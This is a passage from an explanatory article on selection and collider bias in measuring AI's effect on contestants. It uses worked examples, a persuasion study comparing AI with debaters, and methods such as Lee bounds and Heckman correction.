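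The same could happen among programmers who won medals before AI tools existed. Suppose some won mainly through talent and others through eagerness to try every new technique. The eager medallists will tend to be less talented and more likely to take up AI later. Medallists who use AI could then do worse at work than those who don't, even if AI harmed nobody's performance. Randomly assigning who uses AI would prevent this.

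### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. In three of their experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy stance, such as keeping the monarchy, from 0 to 100. Each participant was then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Afterwards, they rated the stance again.

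| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Shift in opinion beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Sample representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top 10% of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
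| 19 professional canvassers | Recruited from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Choosing champions does not bias this comparison, because the researchers picked the persuaders first and then randomly assigned members of the public to talk to a champion or an AI. The people who talked to a champion were therefore, on average, like those who talked to an AI. Choosing persuaders more strictly gives the AI stronger opponents without making their audience easier to persuade.

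The laypeople were selected from 1,154 entrants over four elimination rounds, so some of them probably owed their places partly to luck. Hackenburg and colleagues judged them on new conversations, so their earlier luck did not affect the results. Comparing AI with their tournament scores would have overstated the laypeople's skill.

AI's lead was smaller over debaters than over random laypeople. In NeuroGrid, Hack The Box formed its tiers from the results it was comparing, which could make an advantage seem to shrink. The debaters and laypeople were separate groups before the results existed, so grouping by results can't explain the smaller lead over debaters. But the difference doesn't measure skill alone, since the debaters also had larger bonuses, more practice and about eight hours of paid preparation.

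The 4.6-point lead also uses AI results from all three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's effect separately for the experiment in which the debaters took part, the lead was 6.0 points. That figure is closer to a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

Selection could still occur after assignment. People assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation, because a persuader had to be free. Of those who got a partner, between 3.5% and 5.0% left without giving a final answer, and in two experiments a smaller share left in the AI and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the matching problem did not alter AI's lead, and that AI stayed ahead when they calculated bounds on the bias from people leaving.

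The results describe these experts arguing by text with strangers about ten policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The lead also depended on speed and length. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about the same length and pace as the debaters', it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

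*This House Debates AI* reports a much closer contest. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, won 51.2% of its 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. Raters scored the quality of the debating, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's own opinions. Both results can be right because they concern different models, people and outcomes.

A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. In the June 2026 version of the paper, 18 canvassers raised donations by 6.4% of the bonus and AI raised them by 17.2%. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as nearly three times as effective. The difference of 10.8 points is well established (95% interval 6.4 to 15.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8. In a follow-up survey months later, the effects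 of both AI and humans on opinions had faded substantially, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect on donations.

These leads come from comparing an AI with a person, so they don't measure uplift, and the researchers blocked pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text in their arguments. The closest test of uplift is the coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Choosing champions beforehand doesn't make this before-and-after comparison sound, because only 43 of the 56 debaters returned and all of them received coaching.

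### Describing finalists and predicting their results

Describing finalists does not require a comparison group. If all 100 finalists in a hacking contest truthfully report whether they used AI, and 60 say they did, then exactly 60% of the finalists used it. An organiser can use that figure to decide how much computing power to provide. The statement "finalists who used AI scored lower" can be just as accurate. It becomes a claim about uplift only if reworded as "AI lowered finalists' scores", and neither version describes the eliminated entrants.

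An association created by collider bias can still be useful for prediction. In the first worked contest, finalists with AI succeeded less often than the others. A bookmaker who knew only which finalists had AI would be right to offer longer odds on them, and could do the same the next year if the contest selected people in the same way. But a finalist would not improve their chances by giving up AI. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that accurate prediction does not establish a causal effect.

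*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains the condition with a model that predicts COVID-19 test results. A model built on people tested in London can work well in the North East of England if the same factors decide who gets a test in both places. But it will do worse at predicting infection in the whole population.

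The bookmaker's rule would also fail before the first round, because entrants with AI were more likely to succeed in the whole contest. It could fail in the next final too, even if the organisers kept the same qualifier, because AI is improving every few months. If a newer AI helped only skilled entrants to qualify, as in the third contest, finalists with AI would become the better bet.

### People who never enter

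Even data on all entrants leave out the people who never entered. In *What If I Had Participated?*, Tschisgale and Neumann (2026) compared 282 participants in the German Physics Olympiad with 1,103 pupils at academic-track schools who had not taken part that year. The participants scored more than one standard deviation higher in mathematics and physics skills. Their average interest in physics as a school subject was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.3 for the non-participants.

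Among participants, however, interest hardly predicted who would pass the first round, while mathematics skills were the best predictor. Tschisgale and Neumann explain that participants are already motivated, so those who pass differ from those who don't mainly in skill. Participants' interest scores varied only half as much as other pupils'. A teacher who looked only at participants might wrongly conclude that interest doesn't matter for pupils in general.

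Tschisgale and Neumann then applied their prediction model to the pupils who hadn't taken part. It identified 43 of them (3.9%) as likely to have passed the first round. Of these, 32 had entered a selective science or mathematics competition before, and the other 11 never had.

The 43 are only the pupils to whom the model gave a fairly high chance of passing. Its average predicted chance for all the non-participants was 36%, which implies that nearly 400 of them would have passed. That seems far too many, since the first round takes about five months of voluntary work and many of these pupils had little interest in physics. The model gives interest almost no weight because nearly everyone in its training data had plenty of interest.

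Tschisgale and Neumann acknowledge that they can't check whether the pattern among participants holds for the other pupils, and that predictions are least reliable for pupils unlike any participant. Anyone who applies results from a hacking contest to programmers who never enter one also assumes that a pattern found among participants holds for non-participants.

### When only the elite matter

A national team coach who works only with elite competitors has good reason to ask only about finalists, but that doesn't make finalists with and without AI comparable.

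Finalists who qualified with AI and those who qualified without it will usually differ in skill, unless AI multiplied everyone's chance of advancing by the same factor. A fair comparison needs people who qualified with AI and then competed in the final without it.

The elite can also be a different group with AI than without it, if AI affects who joins. Mathur and Shpitser illustrate the same problem with a company that offers flexible working to reduce sick days. If flexible working persuades people with chronic illnesses to stay, the company will have different employees with the programme than without it. The programme's effect on current staff can therefore differ from the gap in sick days between the two workforces.

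Likewise, the coach can use the gap between finalists with and without AI in the first contest to see how the standard of the final would change if every entrant had AI. The gap does not measure AI's effect on any one finalist.

### Six typical claims

| Claim and its basis | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI access raised people's chances in the contest." Organisers drew lots before the first round and counted everyone. | Sound | The draw made the groups alike, and the analysis kept all entrants. |
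| "AI access improved results in the final." Organisers drew lots among the finalists. | Sound for finalists only | Eliminated entrants might have gained more or less. |
| "Sixty per cent of finalists used AI." Every finalist answered truthfully. | Sound for finalists only | It is a count of finalists and makes no claim about AI's effect. |
| "Finalists who use AI will do worse next year too." The qualifier and the AI stay the same. | Sound for finalists only | The prediction holds while the contest selects the same mix of people. |
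| "Finalists who used AI did worse, so AI holds the best people back." AI was available in the qualifier. | Unsupported | AI may have changed who became a finalist. |
| "AI out-persuaded debate champions, so it would make them more persuasive." Champions and AI argued separately. | Unsupported | No champion argued with AI's help. |

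## Designs and analyses that recover an answer

Organisers can plan how to measure AI's effect on contestants before the contest starts. The right plan depends on whether they are interested in the effect on the contest as a whole, on the work people submit, or on the final alone.

### Counting everyone who entered

The simplest design is to assign AI access at random at entry and give everyone who fails to advance the lowest possible result in the final. In the first worked contest, this gave success rates of 22.0% with AI and 15.5% without it. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, call this a composite strategy. It needs few assumptions, but the result combines AI's effect on reaching the final with any effect it has there. An organiser can use that result to judge whether AI gives entrants an advantage, but it is little help to a coach preparing people for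 the final.

If the final produces scores instead of wins, the analyst must also assign a score to eliminated entrants. Suppose 60% of entrants with AI advance and average 50 points in the final, while 35% of those without AI advance and average 56. If eliminated entrants get 0, AI access raises the average score across all entrants by 10.4 points. If they get 40, the increase is 0.4 points.

The same choice arises in medicine when patients die before doctors can assess them. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, reanalysed a radiotherapy trial in which about 40% of patients died within eight weeks, and gave those patients a quality-of-life score of 0. They stress that analyses using different scores answer different questions, so their results are not competing estimates of the same effect. In a staged competition,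 an alternative is to rank everyone first by the stage they reached and then by their score in the final. This avoids choosing a score for those who were eliminated, but a difference in ranks is harder to interpret.

When the final has a fixed number of places, an entrant with AI may displace one without it. The comparison then shows the advantage of having AI when half the field has it. If everyone had AI, the final would have the same number of people as if nobody did. Organisers can avoid this displacement by admitting everyone who reaches a set score.

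### Judging all the first-round work

When the first round produces an essay, a design or a program, the final's judges can mark every entry without knowing who had access to AI or who advanced. If the organisers assigned AI at random, comparing the marks of entrants with and without it shows how much AI improved the work by the judges' standards, for all entrants. This may differ from the effect on first-round scores, because AI might raise marks on an automatic test without improving anything an expert cares about.

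These marks don't show how the eliminated entrants would have done in the final. The judges would also need time to mark all 400 entries in the worked contest, although a random sample would be enough. Judges may also recognise AI-written work, as the Ghanaian charity's graders learned to do.

### Letting some eliminated entrants continue

To find out how everyone would have done in the final, organisers can invite a random sample of the people they eliminated. Suppose they invite one in five. Each invited person then stands for five eliminated entrants, so the analyst multiplies their results by five, the inverse of their chance of being invited. On average, the worked contest would give these figures:

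| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among finalists | 44 of 120 | 31 of 70 |
| Successes among invited eliminated entrants | 3.2 of 16 | 5.8 of 26 |
| The same successes, multiplied by five | 16 of 80 | 29 of 130 |
| Estimated successes if everyone played | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The false harm of 7.6 percentage points disappears. People can also have different chances of invitation, such as one in two for near misses and one in ten for the rest, as long as the analyst knows those chances and none of them is zero.

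The organisers must find room for 42 more people, and the estimate is less precise. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, compared with 4.6 if all 210 eliminated entrants had played. The invited people also may not turn up and try unless they can win a prize.

### Drawing lots again at the final

Organisers can also assign AI afresh among the finalists, regardless of who had it in the first round, which produces a two-by-two design. Suppose AI helps in the final as it did in the earlier example, raising a skilled finalist's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and an unskilled finalist's from 0.1 to 0.4.

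| AI in the first round | AI in the final | Success among finalists | Success among all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 53.3% | 32.0% |
| Yes | No | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| No | Yes | 57.1% | 20.0% |
| No | No | 44.3% | 15.5% |

The last column shows that using AI only in the first round raises an entrant's chance of success by 6.5 percentage points, and using it only in the final raises it by 4.5. Using AI in both rounds raises it by 16.5 points, more than the sum of the two, because first-round AI brings extra people into the final, where they gain a lot from AI.

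Having AI in the final raises success by 16.7 points among finalists who qualified with it, and by 12.9 points, as found earlier, among those who qualified without it. Comparing 53.3% with 57.1% would bring back the original bias.

This design needs many participants. The 190 finalists split into groups of 60, 60, 35 and 35, and the average effect of 15.3 points has a standard error of about 7 points. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 110 entrants, only about 52 would reach the final, and the standard error would be about 14 points. Some finalists would also lose a tool they had used to qualify, and that disruption may be part of the effect measured among them.

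### Always-advancers

Nobody can redo the draw after a contest ends, but the data may still narrow down the answer. Analysts usually start by grouping entrants by whether they would advance with AI and whether they would advance without it. The shares below are for the first worked contest, assuming that AI never stops anyone from advancing.

| Would advance with AI | Would advance without AI | Share of entrants |
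|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | No | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 40% |

The people in the first row, the always-advancers, are the only entrants who would have a result in the final both with AI and without it.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced this kind of sorting and called it principal stratification. *Informed decision-making* explains that a comparison within one such group is causal because it concerns the same people under both treatments. AI can't move anyone between the groups, because they are defined by what would happen both with and without it, so *Hard, harder, hardest* likens membership to a trait that people had before the trial. Junni Zhang and Rubin later applied the idea to patients who die before doctors can measure an outcome. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* uses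 their four groups to study feeding tubes, and compares results only for patients who would be alive with or without one.

Nobody can identify individual always-advancers, because a finalist who had AI might not have advanced without it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* argues that such a group may be small or even empty, and that determining the effect on it requires assumptions no experiment could refute. Membership also depends on circumstances. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, describe patients who would survive with or without treatment if they were under 60, but not if they were older. Similarly, someone may be an always-advancer in a contest with 100 places but not in one with 50.

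These are good reasons not to base a rule for all entrants on results for the always-advancers. But those results are relevant to a strong contestant who expects to qualify with or without AI and is deciding whether to use it in the final.

### Lee's bounds

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate the largest and smallest effects on this group that are consistent with the data. The method requires random assignment and the assumption that AI never stops anyone from advancing.

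Under that assumption, every finalist without AI is an always-advancer. Their success rate of 44.3% is therefore the always-advancers' rate without AI. The finalists with AI are a mixture of always-advancers and people who needed AI to get there. Because the organisers drew lots, always-advancers make up about 35% of the AI group too, while 60% of that group advanced. The share of AI finalists who needed AI is

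```
trimmed share  =  (0.60 − 0.35) / 0.60  =  0.417
```

That is 50 of the 120, leaving 70 always-advancers. The data don't show which 50, so the method calculates the always-advancers' success rate in the two extreme cases. If all 50 were among the 76 who failed in the final, 44 of the 70 always-advancers succeeded, or 62.9%. If the 50 included all 44 who succeeded, none of the always-advancers succeeded, or 0%. Subtracting 44.3% from each rate gives an effect between −44.3 and +18.6 percentage points.

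This range includes the true effect, zero, but it is wide because AI changed whether so many people advanced. Lee proves that the same data and assumptions can't support a narrower range. If only 76 people had advanced with AI and 33 of them had succeeded, the method would trim 6 people and the range would be −5.7 to +2.9 points. Chance adds further uncertainty at both ends.

The range of possible effects depends on the difference between the groups' advancement rates, not on how many people have no result. Lee studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, where researchers could see wages only for people with jobs. At week 90, about 54% had no wage, but the estimated effect on wages still lay between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the range was −3.7% to 11.2%. An older method, which fills in missing wages with the highest or lowest plausible values, gave a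 range of −75% to +80%.

Data on earlier skill can tighten the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes applying the method separately to people with different traits. In the worked contest, this means trimming 20 of the 80 skilled AI finalists and 30 of the 40 unskilled ones. Combining the results gives a range of −15.7 to +18.6 points. The lower end rises a great deal because the method no longer has to allow for almost every successful finalist having needed AI to qualify.

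Yao used Lee's method to account for uneven exclusions from the Codeforces sample. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method to treatments that vary in amount, which could include hours of AI use. The always-advancers are then the people who would advance at every amount, and the analyst trims the finalists at each amount down to that group's share.

### When AI stops someone from advancing

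The assumption that AI never stops anyone from advancing can easily fail. A strong programmer may trust a chatbot's wrong solution and run out of time, or organisers may disqualify someone for using AI. Lee gives a similar example from Job Corps, in which counselling helps some people find work but persuades others to go back to education.

Suppose AI lowers skilled entrants' chance of advancing from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises unskilled entrants' chance from 0.1 to 0.3. With or without AI, 35% of entrants advance, so no finalists are trimmed and the upper and lower bounds are equal. Of the 70 finalists with AI, 40 are skilled and 23 of the 70 succeed (32.9%), compared with 44.3% of finalists without AI. The method therefore gives an estimated effect of exactly −11.4 points, although AI has no effect on success in the final. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives another such example,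 in which the bounds are 0.02 and 1.46 but the true effect is zero.

Equal advancement rates therefore don't guarantee that comparing finalists is valid. Pham and colleagues point out that comparing survivors is valid if treatment doesn't affect who survives. They call this assumption testable because it implies similar survival in both groups, but a test of survival rates can only refute it, not confirm it. When the rates are equal, Lee suggests also comparing the traits that finalists had before the draw. Here that comparison would reveal the problem, since 57% of finalists with AI are skilled, compared with 86% of those without it.

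Analysts can sometimes calculate bounds without the assumption, though the bounds are wider. If 80% of entrants advance with AI and 60% without it, at most 20% would advance only without AI, so at least 40% must be always-advancers. Lee notes that this works only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. In the first worked contest they add up to 95%, so there might be no always-advancers.

### Using skill measured before AI

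If organisers know how skilled people were before they used AI, they can compare AI users with equally skilled non-users. In the worked contest, 50% of skilled finalists succeed whether or not they use AI, as do 10% of unskilled finalists. Any average of these two comparisons gives the correct effect of zero.

Weighting serves the same purpose in one step, by counting each finalist in inverse proportion to the chance that someone with the same skill and AI access would advance.

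| | Finalists | Chance of advancing | Weight | Weighted finalists | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI | 80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 | 50 |
| Unskilled, with AI | 40 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Skilled, without AI | 60 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 100 | 50 |
| Unskilled, without AI | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Both groups now have 60 successes among 200 people, as they would if everyone had played the final. But the last row is estimated from ten people, one of whom succeeded. If two had succeeded, the rate without AI would rise from 30% to 35%. Weighting would not work if no unskilled person had advanced without AI, because that group would have no results to weight.

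The larger problem is measuring skill well enough. If a test puts one entrant in five in the wrong skill group, comparing finalists within the measured groups and weighting each group's result by its number of finalists removes only about a quarter of the bias. AI still looks harmful by 5.6 points. Unmeasured differences in stamina could also leave some bias.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for skill that nobody has measured. His model has one equation for advancement and one for the final result:

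```
advances if    γ × AI + V  >  cut-off
final result   =  β × AI + U
```

Here γ is what AI adds in the first round and β is what it adds in the final. *V* and *U* contain everything else that affects performance in the first round and the final, respectively. Both include skill, so they tend to be high or low together. A finalist who was unlikely to advance must have had a high *V*, and therefore probably has a high *U*.

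The analyst first estimates each entrant's chance of advancing. If *U* and *V* follow normal distributions, the function *h* from the earlier score model converts that chance into the amount by which a finalist's *U* should exceed the average. Adding this amount to the regression for the final result corrects for the selection.

AI use itself affects the chance of advancing. If nothing else affects that chance, all finalists with AI get one selection correction and all those without it get another, so no regression can separate the correction from AI's effect in the final. The analyst needs a variable that affects who advances but does not directly affect performance in the final.

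Regional quotas could produce finalists with and without AI who are equally skilled on average. In the score model, with AI worth one point and luck and skill equally variable, suppose one region has few places and a cut-off of 2, while another has more places and a cut-off of 1. About 24% of entrants with AI advance in the strict region, and about 24% of those without AI advance in the lenient one. Both groups have a mean skill of 0.92, so any difference between them in the final is AI's effect at that stage.

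This works only if entrants in the two regions are equally good, and organisers often give more places to stronger regions. A region with more places may also prepare its finalists differently. Lee found no suitable variable in Job Corps, because everything that predicted employment, such as education or a criminal record, could also affect wages. A participant in the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* mentions a more promising variable for missing data, the interpersonal skills of interviewers. A contest could similarly assign entries at random to strict and lenient markers in the first round.

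### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Another common method compares people who just qualified with people who just missed. Their first-round scores are nearly the same, so a later difference between them, for example in how many get a job within a year, is probably due to advancing. The comparison estimates the effect of reaching the final on people near the cut-off. It doesn't measure the effect of using AI, because both groups include people who used it.

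Comparing AI users with non-users near the cut-off doesn't help either. In the score model, the mean skill of entrants with a first-round score of *s* is

```
mean skill at score s  =  (s − b × AI) / (1 + v)
```

where *b* is the number of points AI adds and *v* is the variance of luck. When both are 1, AI users are less skilled than non-users with the same score by half a standard deviation. Among all finalists at a cut-off of 1, the gap was only 0.35. Looking only at people with nearly equal scores makes the bias worse, because some of the AI users' points came from AI.

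A regression discontinuity design would measure AI's effect if a score cut-off decided who got AI. For example, organisers might give AI only to entrants who scored below some mark on an earlier test, then compare entrants on either side of that mark.

### A simple sensitivity analysis

When none of these corrections is convincing, an analyst can show how the answer depends on what nobody knows. In the worked contest, this is how AI finalists who needed AI to qualify compare with the always-advancers among them. Let *d* be the always-advancers' success rate minus the rate of those who needed AI. Then

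```
effect on always-advancers  =  observed gap  +  trimmed share × d
```

The observed gap is −7.6 points and the trimmed share is 0.417.

| *d*, in percentage points | Effect on always-advancers, in points |
|---|---|
| −88.0 (lowest possible) | −44.3 |
| 0 | −7.6 |
| 10 | −3.5 |
| 18.3 | 0 |
| 30 | +4.9 |
| 62.9 (highest possible) | +18.6 |

The two extremes are Lee's bounds. To claim that AI harms finalists, an organiser would have to argue that *d* is below 18.3, meaning that people who needed AI to qualify do nearly as well in the final as people who didn't need it. That would be hard to defend in a contest that tests similar skills in both rounds.

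First-round scores can suggest a realistic value. If AI adds about ten points to every user's score, the AI users who needed it to qualify are the finalists who beat the cut-off by less than ten points. The organiser can compare their results in the final with those of the other AI users.

Sensitivity analyses can give very different impressions of the same result. Yao ran two on the difference between Codeforces users on and off the finals rosters. By the first, an unmeasured trait would have to matter about twelve times as much as the measured ones to remove the difference. By the second, it would need to explain only 2.4% of the remaining variation in both practice and rating gains, compared with the 15.7% that users' earlier ratings explain. The first figure sounds reassuring partly because adding earlier ratings to the analysis hardly changed the difference. The second means that a fairly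 weak trait could remove the difference, so Yao is right to call the result suggestive.

### The counts to publish

Readers can do many of these calculations themselves if organisers publish a few counts for each group and stage. The table shows these counts for the first worked contest, with some invented absences from the final.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 200 | 200 |
| Used AI in the first round | 200 | 0 |
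| Have a first-round score | 200 | 200 |
| Advanced | 120 | 70 |
| Used AI in the final | 114 | 0 |
| Have a result in the final | 114 | 68 |
| Succeeded in the final | 42 | 30 |

The rows for advancing and for having a result need to be separate, because an eliminated entrant and an absent finalist pose different problems. Pham and colleagues make the equivalent distinction at every visit in the radiotherapy trial, between patients who had died and those who were alive without a quality-of-life score. At eight weeks, of the 341 patients who had several doses, 122 had a score, 90 were alive without one and 129 had died. Of the 345 who had a single dose, 126 had a score, 81 were alive without one and 138 had died.

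If people chose whether to use AI, the columns should be users, non-users and people whose use is unknown. Every row should count the same thing, either people or teams. Organisers who tested skill beforehand can publish the same table for each skill level so that readers can stratify or weight the results. If the final produces scores, organisers also need to publish the distribution of scores in each group, because Lee's method trims the highest or lowest scores.
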